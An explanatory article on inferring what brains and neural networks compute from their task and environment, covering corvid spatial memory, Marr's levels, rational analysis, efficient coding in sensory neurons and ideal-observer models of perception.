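# Inferring what a neural system computes from its environment and task

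## What does it mean to infer a computation from a system's task and surroundings?

Researchers can study what a brain circuit computes by recording from its parts and tracing its wiring. They can do the same with an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples. They can also start with the problem the system had to solve, its surroundings and the resources it had, work out what a good solution would look like, and check whether the system behaves that way. Biologists have long used this reasoning to study beaks and wings, and neuroscientists and psychologists use it to study sensory neurons and human perception. Since large language models arrived, some computer scientists have applied it to them too.

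Clark's nutcracker is a relative of the crow that lives in the mountains of western North America. In an autumn with a heavy cone crop, a single bird buries between 22,000 and 33,000 pine seeds in more than 7,000 places, and conifer seeds make up 80 to 100 percent of its winter diet. The western scrub jay lives lower down, where winters are milder. It buries about 6,000 seeds in a good year and eats a wider range of foods. In *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, Balda and Kamil describe how they predicted from such facts that the species that depend most on buried seeds would have better memory for places. They expected nutcrackers and pinyon jays, which also store heavily, to remember places better than scrub jays and Mexican jays.

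In their first test the birds hid seeds in sand-filled holes in a laboratory floor and came back seven days later. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays found seeds in a larger share of the holes they probed than scrub jays did. That result is weak on its own, because a species can do badly when the reward or the apparatus happens to suit it less. For this reason Kamil, Balda and Olson (1994), in *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in the Radial-Arm Maze Analog*, argued for testing the same species on very different tasks. In their own experiment each bird emptied four holes, left the room for five minutes, and returned to eight open holes, where only the four new ones held food. All four species began at about the same level, and then nutcrackers and pinyon jays did better than the other two. The differences disappeared at longer delays, which were presented in random order.

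The most telling comparison used two tasks on a computer screen. In one, birds saw a coloured spot and, after a delay, had to peck the colour they had not seen. The species did not differ significantly. In the other, the same birds had to remember where a spot had appeared, and nutcrackers did far better than all three jay species. If nutcrackers were simply cleverer, or calmer in captivity, they should have done better on colour too. Pinyon jays fit the prediction less well. They can bury up to 26,000 seeds in a year, yet they did no better on the location task than the two species that store little. The prediction broadly held, most firmly for nutcrackers, the species at the extreme of food storing.

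### Marr's cash register

These results don't explain how a nutcracker's brain stores several thousand locations. In his book *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr gave what became the standard account of that gap, using a supermarket cash register as an example.

At the most abstract level, which researchers now call the computational level, the question is what the device does and why. Marr explained why a cash register adds rather than multiplies by starting from what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should leave its price unchanged. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether shoppers sort them into two piles and pay for each separately. An item bought and then returned for a refund should cost nothing overall. These are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses.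 Marr concluded that they define addition, so addition is the right operation for the register to perform.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. If a register charged the cube root of *a*³ + *b*³ for two items priced *a* and *b*, a three-dollar item and a four-dollar item would together cost about $4.50, but all four rules would still hold. Excluding such alternatives requires another rule, such as that *n* items at one cent each cost *n* cents. Addition is then the only operation that satisfies all the rules for prices in whole cents. The error doesn't undermine Marr's larger point, but it shows that a list of requirements can seem complete and still allow a second solution.

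The level below the computational level is the choice of a representation and an algorithm. The register might hold prices as decimal digits and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when a sum exceeds nine, or it might use binary. The next level down is the physical device. A child with a pencil and a circuit of transistors can follow the same carrying procedure. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) wrote that the problem mostly determines the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the algorithm depends on both.

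These levels constrain one another only loosely, so a researcher can be right about one level and wrong about the next. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm in 1976 for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human observers convinced them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they proposed another algorithm without changing the computational theory.

Marr nevertheless put the computational level first. He argued that an algorithm is easier to understand once one knows what problem it solves. He compared studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying feathers without aerodynamics.

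### Two senses of "function"

Marr's top level covers both what a system computes and why, and the word "function" can refer to either. A function in the mathematical sense maps inputs to outputs, such as a list of prices to their total. In the biological sense, a function is the purpose that selection or training shaped a system to serve, as the heart's function is to pump blood. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, call explanations by purpose "purposive" and contrast them with mechanistic ones, which analyse a system's internal causal structure. They leave open whether evolution or learning shaped the system.

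The two senses are easy to separate, because a system can carry out its usual mapping and still fail at its purpose. Marr mentions a jumping spider whose retina consists of two diagonal strips arranged in a V. If an object in front of the spider has a red V on its back, the spider has found a mate; if not, perhaps a meal. We can describe the spider's visual system as a mapping that produces one response to red Vs and another to other small objects, or by its purpose, which is to find mates. If the spider sees a scrap of paper with a red V painted on it, the mapping produces its usual output, which we can call a mistake only by reference to the system's purpose.

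A trained network's mapping is what the finished network computes on any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Its purpose is what training rewarded, which does not imply that the network wants anything. To infer the mapping from the purpose is to use what selection or training favoured to predict how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. The prediction can be wrong, because selection and training can fall short of what they favour, or achieve it only under the conditions in which they operated.

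### Rational analysis, step by step

The psychologist John R. Anderson turned this reasoning into a six-step procedure, which he called rational analysis. Chater and Oaksford work through the steps for Anderson's account of memory.

1. *State the goal.* A memory system should make each item as available as it is likely to be needed.
2. *Describe the environment.* Each item has a probability *p* of being useful now, which depends on its history of use. Someone who read a fact about Iraq one sentence ago will probably need it for the next sentence. If the last mention was several days ago, probably not.
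3. *State the constraints*, and assume as little as possible. Anderson supposed that the system searches memories one at a time, at a fixed cost *C* for each.
4. *Derive the best solution.* If a retrieved memory brings a gain *G*, the search should stop once *pG* falls below *C*.
5. *Test it against data.* On Anderson's model of the environment, and with the context held constant, *p* declines with the time *t* since an item was stored roughly as *At*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *A* and *k* are constants. Recall should therefore drop steeply at first and then more and more slowly.
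6. *Revise* the theory and go round again.

On this account, forgetting is what a well-adapted memory would do, although it is usually considered a defect of storage or retrieval. This conclusion requires hardly any assumptions about how memory works internally. As Anderson (1991) put it in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, the predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment rather than the assumed structure of the mind.

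The inferred computation therefore depends mostly on how the theorist describes the environment, and critics have objected that a theorist who is free to imagine the environment can imagine one that fits the data. The remedy is to measure the environment. In 1991, Anderson and Lael Schooler treated each word in a *New York Times* headline as a demand on the reader's memory and found that such demands recur over time in much the way the model had assumed. Headlines only roughly represent what a person encounters in life, but the researchers did not choose them to match a forgetting curve.

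Deriving the best solution carries a different risk, which Chater and Oaksford acknowledge. Rational analysis assumes that a system that performs well will resemble the one that performs best, but good solutions can differ greatly from the best one. For example, when a salesman must visit a set of towns, there are usually many routes almost as short as the shortest one, and they can pass through the towns in quite different orders. Similarly, if evolution or training produced a good solution that isn't optimal, the optimal one may be a poor guide to it. Chater and Oaksford think the problem does not arise in practice for many aspects of cognition, but one cannot tell in advance which ones.

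Anderson characterised a problem by its goal, its environment and the limits on the system that solves it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies these three factors to machine learning. It illustrates each with a human weakness that arises where people's present lives or physical makeup are poorly suited to what is asked of them.

| Anderson's factor | Counterpart in a network | A human mismatch of the same kind |
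|---|---|---|
| Goal | Training objective | Back pain, in a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs |
| Environment | Training distribution: the range and frequency of the training examples | A taste for fat that served well when fatty food was scarce |
| Computational limits | Architecture | The blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina |

Someone studying an artificial neural network has a large advantage over someone studying a brain region. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) observes that people write down a network's training objective explicitly, so the analysis can start from something they understand well. For a language model, the main objective is to predict the next word or piece of a word. Nobody has written down the objective of a brain region, and finding a plausible candidate is itself a hard problem.

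### What recordings alone did not reveal about a microprocessor

Given that difficulty, one might skip the question of purpose and try to infer the computation from recordings alone. Neuroscientists can now record from far more cells than they could a generation ago, and perhaps enough recordings would reveal the computation.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on a system whose workings they already knew. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, that was accurate down to each of its 3,510 transistors. Its "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, each simulated for its first ten seconds. They ran the standard analyses with the complete wiring diagram in hand, and they could read or disable any transistor at will, which no neuroscientist can do with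 a brain.

They began with lesions, forcing each transistor permanently on and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for exactly one game. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that only one of the games happened to depend on, but a neuroscientist who found cells like these might conclude that they form a Donkey Kong region. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had described a similar thought experiment, in which a neuropsychologist collects computers with hammer damage. She correctly finds that those with no picture share a damaged video card, but she still does not know how a computer works.

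Tuning curves, which plot a cell's activity against a property of a stimulus, were misleading in a different way. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed, although Jonas and Kording knew that none of the transistors they plotted was directly related to pixel brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but on the chip these rhythms were by-products. An analysis of which regions' activity predicts which others' found some real connections but missed others, including the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall. The most successful method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those variables are important, but knowing them is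 not enough to explain how the chip executes an instruction.

Jonas and Kording themselves raise the obvious objection that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Neurons are analogue and noisy, have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and work slowly and massively in parallel. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Brain areas may also be more modular, in which case the tuning of a single cell would reveal more about its role. They reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it is deterministic, and it is open to any experiment. If the methods fail on the chip, it is hard to see why they should do better on a more complicated system.

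The reply is persuasive about the methods, but it gives less support to the alternative. Jonas and Kording remark that better theories would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them. But they did not try to derive the adder from the chip's task, and it is not clear that anyone could have derived it from the games. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine. Its designers built it to execute instructions, and Donkey Kong is one list of instructions. An investigator who took "plays Donkey Kong" as the goal in Anderson's first step would have started with the wrong problem, and care in the later steps would not have corrected it.

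### Function, algorithm and behaviour in new conditions

Reasoning from a system's task and surroundings can lead to three kinds of claims, and evidence for one kind does not automatically support another. The first kind is about what a capacity is for. For example, the comparison of bird species supports the claim that good spatial memory serves the recovery of buried food. Part of the support comes from how the species are related. Pinyon jays are closely related to scrub jays and Mexican jays and only distantly related to nutcrackers, so shared ancestry would predict that their memory resembles that of the other jays. On most of the tests, it resembled the nutcrackers' memory instead.

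A claim about the algorithm needs other experiments. A bird that buries seeds has a reason to remember places, but it could do so using the geometry of landmarks, the direction of the sun, or both. Balda and Kamil report evidence for both. Nutcrackers can learn geometric rules about the relative positions of landmarks. When experimenters shifted the birds' internal clocks so that they misjudged the sun's direction, nutcrackers, pinyon jays and scrub jays dug in the places expected if they were using the sun. A description of how these birds live and store seeds would not have singled out the sun compass in advance.

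The clock-shift result bears equally on the remaining kind of claim, predictions about what a system will do in new conditions. Knowing only the function is enough to make some good predictions. It led Balda and Kamil to expect that nutcrackers would be good at remembering spots on a computer screen, which no wild nutcracker has needed to do, and they were. But someone who knew only that these birds are good at finding their seeds would have expected a clock-shifted bird to find them too. Predicting that it would dig in the wrong place, and where, required knowing how it finds its way.

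## How do the statistics of natural signals predict what sensory neurons do?

Balda and Kamil could predict which birds would remember places better, but not by how much. Predictions about sensory neurons can be more exact, because researchers can measure the light or sound that reaches an animal and calculate how a neuron with known limits should respond to it. Most of these calculations assume the efficient coding hypothesis, the idea that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural signals as their limits allow.

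The physiologist Horace Barlow gave the hypothesis its first detailed form in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). He discussed three possible functions of a sensory relay, where nerve cells pass signals to other nerve cells, and thought that a relay might have more than one. It might pick out "passwords", stimuli with special significance for the animal, such as the small moving objects that make a frog snap. It might be a filter that other parts of the nervous system adjust. Or it might recode messages so that they become less redundant but lose little information.

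Barlow compared redundancy reduction to an editor's refusal to print old news. Neighbouring patches of a white wall are usually about equally bright, so a pathway that transmits both brightnesses in full wastes some of its capacity. To make the idea precise, he assumed noiseless nerve fibres that at any moment either send an impulse or do not. He knew this was too simple, and later versions of the theory added noise.

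### Entropy and mutual information

Barlow took his definitions from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If a neuron's *n*th possible response occurs with probability *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, the entropy of its responses is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*n*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*n*</sub>.

If a neuron uses four responses equally often, their entropy is two bits, the most that four responses allow. If it gives one response 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

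Noise also makes responses vary, so varied responses are not necessarily informative. Mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the average entropy that remains when the stimulus is held constant from the total entropy of the responses. It also equals how much seeing the response reduces an observer's uncertainty about the stimulus, on average. Bialek (2002) points out in *Thinking about the brain* that the entropy of a neuron's responses therefore limits how much the neuron can convey about anything, even if nobody yet knows what it responds to.

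### The response curve of a fly neuron

In a fly's eye, photoreceptors pass their signals to large monopolar cells, which respond to changes in brightness with graded changes in voltage. The voltage has to stay within a fixed range. If it rises steeply with contrast (the difference between a point's brightness and the average), the cell separates similar contrasts well but soon reaches its maximum. With a gentle rise, the cell covers every contrast but separates them poorly.

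The neurobiologist Simon Laughlin used information theory to find the best compromise. Bialek gives the derivation for light intensity, and the same steps work for contrast.

1. Write the voltage as *V* = *g*(*c*) + noise, where *c* is the contrast and *g* is the response curve. Assume that the noise is small and the same at every contrast.
2. When the contrast is constant, only the noise varies, and its entropy does not depend on *g*. Maximising mutual information therefore means maximising the entropy of *V*.
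3. If the only limits are a lowest and a highest voltage, entropy is greatest when all voltages between them are equally likely.
4. Contrasts in a narrow interval d*c* produce voltages in an interval d*V* with the same total probability, so *P*(*V*) d*V* = *p*(*c*) d*c*. Since *P*(*V*) is constant, the slope of the curve has to be proportional to *p*(*c*). The curve should be steepest where contrasts are most common.
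5. Adding up the slope from the lowest contrast gives *g*(*c*) = *V*<sub>min</sub> + (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>) *F*(*c*). Here *F*(*c*) is the cumulative distribution, the share of natural contrasts at or below *c*.

Engineers call this operation histogram equalisation and use it to improve photographs. Suppose, for example, that natural contrasts take eight values, from darkest to brightest, and that noise limits the cell to four distinguishable voltage levels.

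| Contrast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Cumulative distribution | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 15/16 | 1 |
| Voltage level, evenly spaced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Voltage level, matched to the distribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With even spacing, the cell uses each outer level an eighth of the time and each middle level three-eighths of the time, which gives 1.81 bits. The matched cell gives each of the two most common contrasts its own level and merges the rarer ones, so it uses every level a quarter of the time and conveys the full two bits.

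Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, compared this prediction with real cells. He built an electronic light detector with the same aperture and colour sensitivity as the fly's retina and scanned natural scenes with it to find how often each contrast occurs. He recorded the peak voltage of large monopolar cells when the contrast suddenly rose or fell. Their response curve closely followed the cumulative distribution of those contrasts. The agreement is impressive because the theory had no free parameters. Bialek notes, however, that the calculation ignores how signals change over time.

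If a neuron's response curve depends on the distribution of its inputs, the curve should change when the distribution does. At dusk, the light from every surface falls by about the same factor, so the distribution of intensities shifts on a logarithmic scale without changing shape. Bialek reports that the response curves of many visual neurons shift in roughly the same way. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result for H1, a fly neuron that responds to horizontal motion. H1's response curve became shallower and covered a wider range when experimenters made the motion more variable, and became steeper when they made it less variable.

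Laughlin's data fit another objective better. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) starts from the fact that mutual information ignores the size of errors. The eight-contrast example shows why this could matter. With the matched code, someone can correctly name the exact contrast from the voltage level 75 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for even spacing. But the matched code can confuse contrasts two steps apart, and the average squared error of the best estimate is 0.34, compared with 0.23.

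Park and Pillow calculated the response curve that minimises the average of |error|<sup>*p*</sup> for different values of *p*. This is equivalent to maximising information as *p* approaches zero, and to minimising mean squared error at *p* = 2. They took the contrast distribution and ten response measurements from Laughlin's published graphs. The root-mean-square difference between the curve and the measurements was 0.051 of the full response range for the information-maximising curve and 0.015 for *p* = 1/2. The cells use middle voltages more often than information maximisation predicts, and extreme voltages less often.

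This clearly describes the cells better, but it may not explain them. Park and Pillow chose the exponent that fitted best, whereas Laughlin had no exponent to fit. One-half was also the smallest exponent above zero that they tried, so the best value could be lower. Schaffner and colleagues provide some independent support. They studied which code earns an animal the most reward when it repeatedly chooses between two natural stimuli, and found that it coincided with the *p* = 1/2 solution. For H1, however, the best exponent was 5.75, and it rose to 8.5 when Park and Pillow assumed that extreme motions were more common. They regard those values as descriptions of one recording, not as estimates of what the neuron optimises.

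### Noise and redundancy in the retina

A population of neurons can also waste capacity when its cells send redundant signals. Neighbouring points in a natural image usually have similar brightness, so neighbouring cells that responded only to brightness would largely duplicate one another. When noise is low, the most informative population removes this redundancy by having each cell respond to the difference between the brightness at the centre of its receptive field (the part of the scene that affects it) and the brightness of the surround. This weakens the broad, gradual variations that dominate natural images relative to fine detail. Researchers call this whitening, because ideally the output has equal power at every spatial frequency, from coarse patterns to fine ones.

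Noise changes the prediction. In dim light, the difference between neighbouring points is small compared with the noise, so averaging them is better than subtracting one from the other. Atick and Redlich derived this change from information maximisation, and according to Park and Pillow, it agrees with measurements of retinal receptive fields.

In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested the whitening idea on 172 ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain. They showed two marmoset retinas flickering white noise and then a naturalistic movie with simulated eye movements. In white noise, the brightness of each square is independent of its neighbours, so there is no spatial correlation for surrounds to remove. If the whitening idea is right, surrounds should be stronger during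 the movie.

The surrounds were stronger in all four groups of cells, as predicted. The researchers then passed the movie through the receptive fields they had estimated, to see whether the stronger surrounds whitened it. The surrounds contributed significantly to whitening only in the ON parasol cells, where the receptive fields measured with white noise also whitened the movie. In the other three groups, the surrounds did little whitening, although whitening was supposed to explain why they had become stronger.

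Weak whitening might still be optimal under a different objective. Park and Pillow show that when large errors are penalized especially heavily, the best population whitens less, even with almost no noise. In some cases its responses should be more correlated than the image itself. But if theorists can choose the objective after seeing the data, they can call either strong or weak whitening optimal. Park and Pillow acknowledge that different combinations of objective and constraint can make the same code optimal, so the objective needs evidence from outside the recordings, such as measurements of how much different errors harm the animal.

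### Sparse coding and the visual cortex

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes, respond to edges or bars at a particular place, orientation and scale. Removing correlations between pairs of neurons does not explain these preferences. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, illustrate this with principal components analysis, which finds uncorrelated patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of images. The patterns spread across the whole image patch, and most do not resemble any known cortical receptive field. They also look the same when the method is applied to noise that has the same power as the images at each spatial frequency but no real edges.

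Olshausen and Field proposed that the cortex uses a sparse code, in which a large set of patterns is available but each image needs only a few. They described an image *I*(*x*, *y*) as a sum of patterns *φ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, *y*), each multiplied by a coefficient *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, and looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

*E* = Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*φ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, *y*)]<sup>2</sup> + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *S*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>/*σ*).

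The first term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second penalises activity that is spread over many coefficients. One choice for *S*(*x*) is log(1 + *x*<sup>2</sup>). With *σ* = 1, *S* sums to about 1.39 for two coefficients of 1, but only about 1.10 for a single coefficient of √2, which has the same sum of squares. The constant *σ* sets the scale of the coefficients, and *λ* sets how strongly sparseness is weighted against accuracy.

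Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. The program found the best coefficients for each patch and periodically adjusted the patterns to reduce the reconstruction error. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become small, oriented and selective for a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells, although the objective contained nothing about edges or orientation. When the training images were instead made from isolated pixels or from gratings, the same procedure recovered those elements, so the resemblance to simple cells depended on the photographs.

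The match is only approximate. The learned receptive fields were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, whereas those of simple cells are about twice as long as they are wide. The learned fields responded to spatial frequencies spanning 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells (an octave is a doubling of frequency). Olshausen and Field also left some properties unexplained, including why many simple cells prefer one direction of motion. They did not account for the highly nonlinear responses of neurons further along the visual pathway, which researchers now often model with deep networks.

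Cortical neurons also respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, while the sparse coding model gives each image one set of coefficients. Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli (2025), in *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability*, use a different theory to explain how neurons in macaque visual cortex share this variability. They assume that the neurons' function is inference, and that the joint activity of pairs of neurons represents probabilistic inferences about features of the image. Natural statistics remain central to this explanation.

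The size of the cortex is a problem for the original idea of economy. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) notes that the two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex has about a billion neurons. He had once hoped that most of these neurons fire so rarely that the cortex adds little capacity, but estimates of firing rates rose as researchers began recording from unanaesthetised animals. If capacity increases along the pathway and the information cannot, redundancy must increase. Sparse coding fits these numbers better than compression does, because it can use more patterns than the image has dimensions, as long as few are active at once.

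### How many neurons for each stimulus?

Many sensory neurons respond most strongly to a preferred value, such as a particular orientation or pitch, and less to values on either side. In *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016) asked how a population of such neurons should divide its resources among stimuli when some occur more often than others.

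Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of a stimulus value *s*. The population has *N* neurons, and *d*(*s*) is the number of them per unit of *s*. Their maximum firing rate is *g*(*s*), and a limit *R* on total firing represents the energy supply. Ganguli and Simoncelli assumed that neighbouring tuning curves overlap by the same amount everywhere, so tuning curves are narrower where neurons are more densely packed. The accuracy of the code at *s* is then proportional to *d*(*s*)<sup>2</sup>*g*(*s*), and maximising information comes close to solving

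maximise ∫ *p*(*s*) log[*d*(*s*)<sup>2</sup>*g*(*s*)] d*s*, with ∫ *d*(*s*) d*s* = *N* and ∫ *p*(*s*)*g*(*s*) d*s* = *R*.

Slightly increasing the density of neurons at *s* improves the objective at a rate of 2*p*(*s*)/*d*(*s*). If this rate were higher for one stimulus than for another, moving neurons towards the first would help, so at the optimum the rate is the same everywhere, which gives *d*(*s*) = *Np*(*s*). The benefit of a higher firing rate and the energy it uses are both proportional to *p*(*s*), so the best maximum rate is the same for all neurons. The discrimination threshold, the smallest difference an observer can detect, should then be proportional to 1/*p*(*s*). If vertical edges were twice as common as diagonal ones, twice as many neurons should prefer them, with tuning curves half as wide, and the smallest difference in angle people can detect should be half as large for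 vertical edges as for diagonal ones.

Ganguli and Simoncelli tested these relations for the orientation, spatial frequency and speed of visual patterns, and for the frequency of sounds and the rate at which their loudness fluctuates. To estimate how often each value occurs naturally, they used 816 photographs and almost four hours of sound recordings, including animal calls and a walk around a university campus. The neural data came from cats and monkeys, and the thresholds from people.

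Predictions of human thresholds based on the environmental distribution were very accurate for four of the attributes. For the four attributes with data on tuning widths, the predicted widths accounted for 40 to 69 percent of the variance. That was at least 93 percent of the variance that a power-law curve with two more free parameters could explain, so most of the unexplained variance was scatter among neurons.

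Speed was a weaker test because it is hard to measure how often each speed occurs on the retina. Ganguli and Simoncelli instead inferred the distribution from human thresholds and used it to predict the neurons' properties. Agreement shows that neurons and perception are related as the theory requires, but not that either matches the environment. The counts of neurons preferring each value are also uncertain, because electrodes may sample some kinds of cell more often than others.

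Another objective would give a different allocation. In the same model, minimising average squared error makes density proportional to the square root of *p*(*s*), and thresholds proportional to *p*(*s*)<sup>−1/4</sup>. A stimulus sixteen times as common as another should then have a threshold half as large, whereas maximising information makes it one-sixteenth as large. Ganguli and Simoncelli found that their theory fitted the data far better than a proposal that sensory systems optimise discrimination. They also found, as information maximisation predicts, no systematic relation between a neuron's maximum firing rate and its preferred stimulus.

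### Information and action

Even an accurate account of how much information neurons transmit may miss what an animal needs. Park and Pillow give the example of two students taking an exam with four options per question. One can always exclude two options but has to guess between the others. The other gives one option an 80 percent probability, is right about it 80 percent of the time, and considers the other three equally likely. The first student has slightly more information, 1 bit per question against 0.96, but can expect to answer only half the questions correctly.

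Because neural activity uses energy, it matters even more which information an animal can use. Młynarski and Hermundstad (2018), in *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference*, derived codes that balance the energy needed for precise signals against errors in inferring what matters for behaviour. The best codes become more precise after the stimulus distribution changes and less precise once it is familiar. On this account, the gradual decline in many neurons' firing during continued stimulation can be a way to save energy. Młynarski and Tkačik (2022), in *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation*, built a model of visual cortex that adjusts its code to the current task. It needed much less neural activity without losing accuracy at that task. Both papers show which codes a trade-off between energy and accuracy would favour and how it could explain known phenomena, but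 they don't establish that real neurons optimise this trade-off.

Barlow later argued that a highly compressed code makes learning difficult. To learn that one event predicts another, an animal has to estimate how often each occurs. Ten on-off neurons are enough to give each of 1,000 situations its own pattern of activity. But each neuron then takes part in about half the patterns, so its activity is a poor record of how often any one situation has occurred. In the simplest model Barlow describes, counting reliably takes about as many neurons as there are situations, which is a hundred times more than a theorist would predict by assuming that the brain only had to transmit the 1,000 patterns.

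## What can be learned by comparing behaviour with the best possible performance?

Efficient coding theories predict how neurons should carry signals, but an animal also has to act on those signals, which are usually noisy and ambiguous. To study this, researchers compare the behaviour of people or animals with the calculated performance of an ideal observer, a theoretical device that performs a task as well as the available information allows. Noise makes some errors unavoidable even for an ideal observer, but no real observer with the same information can do better on average.

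"Optimal" has no fixed meaning on its own. Simoncelli (2009), in *Optimal Estimation in Sensory Systems*, stresses that it depends on everything the theorist has specified:

- The *prior*, *p*(*x*), is the probability of each possible state of the world *x* before the current evidence arrives.
- The *likelihood*, *p*(*m*|*x*), is the probability of getting the measurement *m* if the state is *x*. It describes the noise.
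- The *cost function*, *L*(*x*, *a*), says how bad the response *a* is when the true state is *x*.
- The *decision rule* turns each measurement into a response. A theorist may limit the choice to rules that neurons could carry out, although nobody has a full list of those.

Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each state given the measurement: *p*(*x*|*m*) = *p*(*m*|*x*)*p*(*x*)/*p*(*m*). The ideal observer then chooses the response *a* with the lowest expected loss, Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*|*m*)*L*(*x*, *a*).

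Suppose that apples from an orchard weigh 150 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 20 grams, and a kitchen scale shows 190 grams for one of them. If the weights and the scale's errors both follow normal distributions, and the cost is the squared error, the best estimate is

150 + *w*(190 − 150), with *w* = 20<sup>2</sup>/(20<sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sup>2</sup>),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scale's errors.

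| Scale's error, *σ* | Weight on the reading, *w* | Best estimate | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 0.8 | 182 g | 8.9 g |
| 20 g | 0.5 | 170 g | 14.1 g |
| 40 g | 0.2 | 158 g | 17.9 g |

The less precise the scale, the closer the estimate is to the orchard's average. Someone who follows this rule will on average underestimate heavy apples and overestimate light ones, yet no other rule gives a smaller average squared error. So a systematic bias is not evidence that an observer is performing badly.

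The best estimate also depends on the cost function. If underestimating by a gram is three times as bad as overestimating by a gram, the best estimate is the one with a 75 percent chance of exceeding the apple's true weight. For the scale with an error of 20 grams, that is about 180 grams instead of 170.

Differences in how much a false report mattered explain an old disagreement, recounted by Bialek, about how little light people can see. In the early 1940s, Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne in New York found that people needed five to seven photons to see a flash, while van der Velden in the Netherlands found that two were enough. Barlow pointed out that the light-sensitive molecules in the eye occasionally react to heat as if a photon had arrived. Each molecule does so about once in a thousand years, but a receptor cell contains a billion of them, so each cell gives a false signal roughly once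 a minute. The New York group included trials without a flash and wanted no false reports, so their observers had to demand more evidence. Van der Velden accepted some false reports. The two groups' observers could therefore have needed different numbers of photons even if their eyes were equally good.

### Motion illusions and a prior for slow speeds

A moving edge seen through a small window reveals only its motion perpendicular to the edge. The visual system has to combine many of these partial measurements, and the result is sometimes wrong. For example, a thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both contrasts.

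Older explanations relied on rules for combining the motions of edges. One rule picks the only velocity consistent with all the edges, which gives horizontal motion. Another averages the edges' perpendicular velocities, which gives diagonal motion for the thin rhombus. Neither rule fits all the observations, so the visual system would have to switch rules depending on contrast and shape.

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, replaced these rules with one ideal observer. They assumed that measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. Their prior is a normal distribution of velocities centred on zero. For a single striped pattern drifting at speed *v*, their formula reduces to

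estimated speed = *v* × *c*<sup>2</sup>/(*c*<sup>2</sup> + *k*),

where *c* is the contrast and *k* is larger when the noise is greater or the prior is narrower. If *c*<sup>2</sup> is four times *k*, the estimate is 80 percent of the true speed. Halving the contrast brings it down to 50 percent. People do see low-contrast patterns as slower, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

The same reasoning explains how the rhombus appears to move. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so a wide range of velocities is almost equally plausible, and the diagonal ones are slower. At low contrast, the prior is strong enough to shift the estimate towards these diagonal velocities. The edges of a fat rhombus differ more in direction, so the range of plausible velocities is narrower and the prior has less effect.

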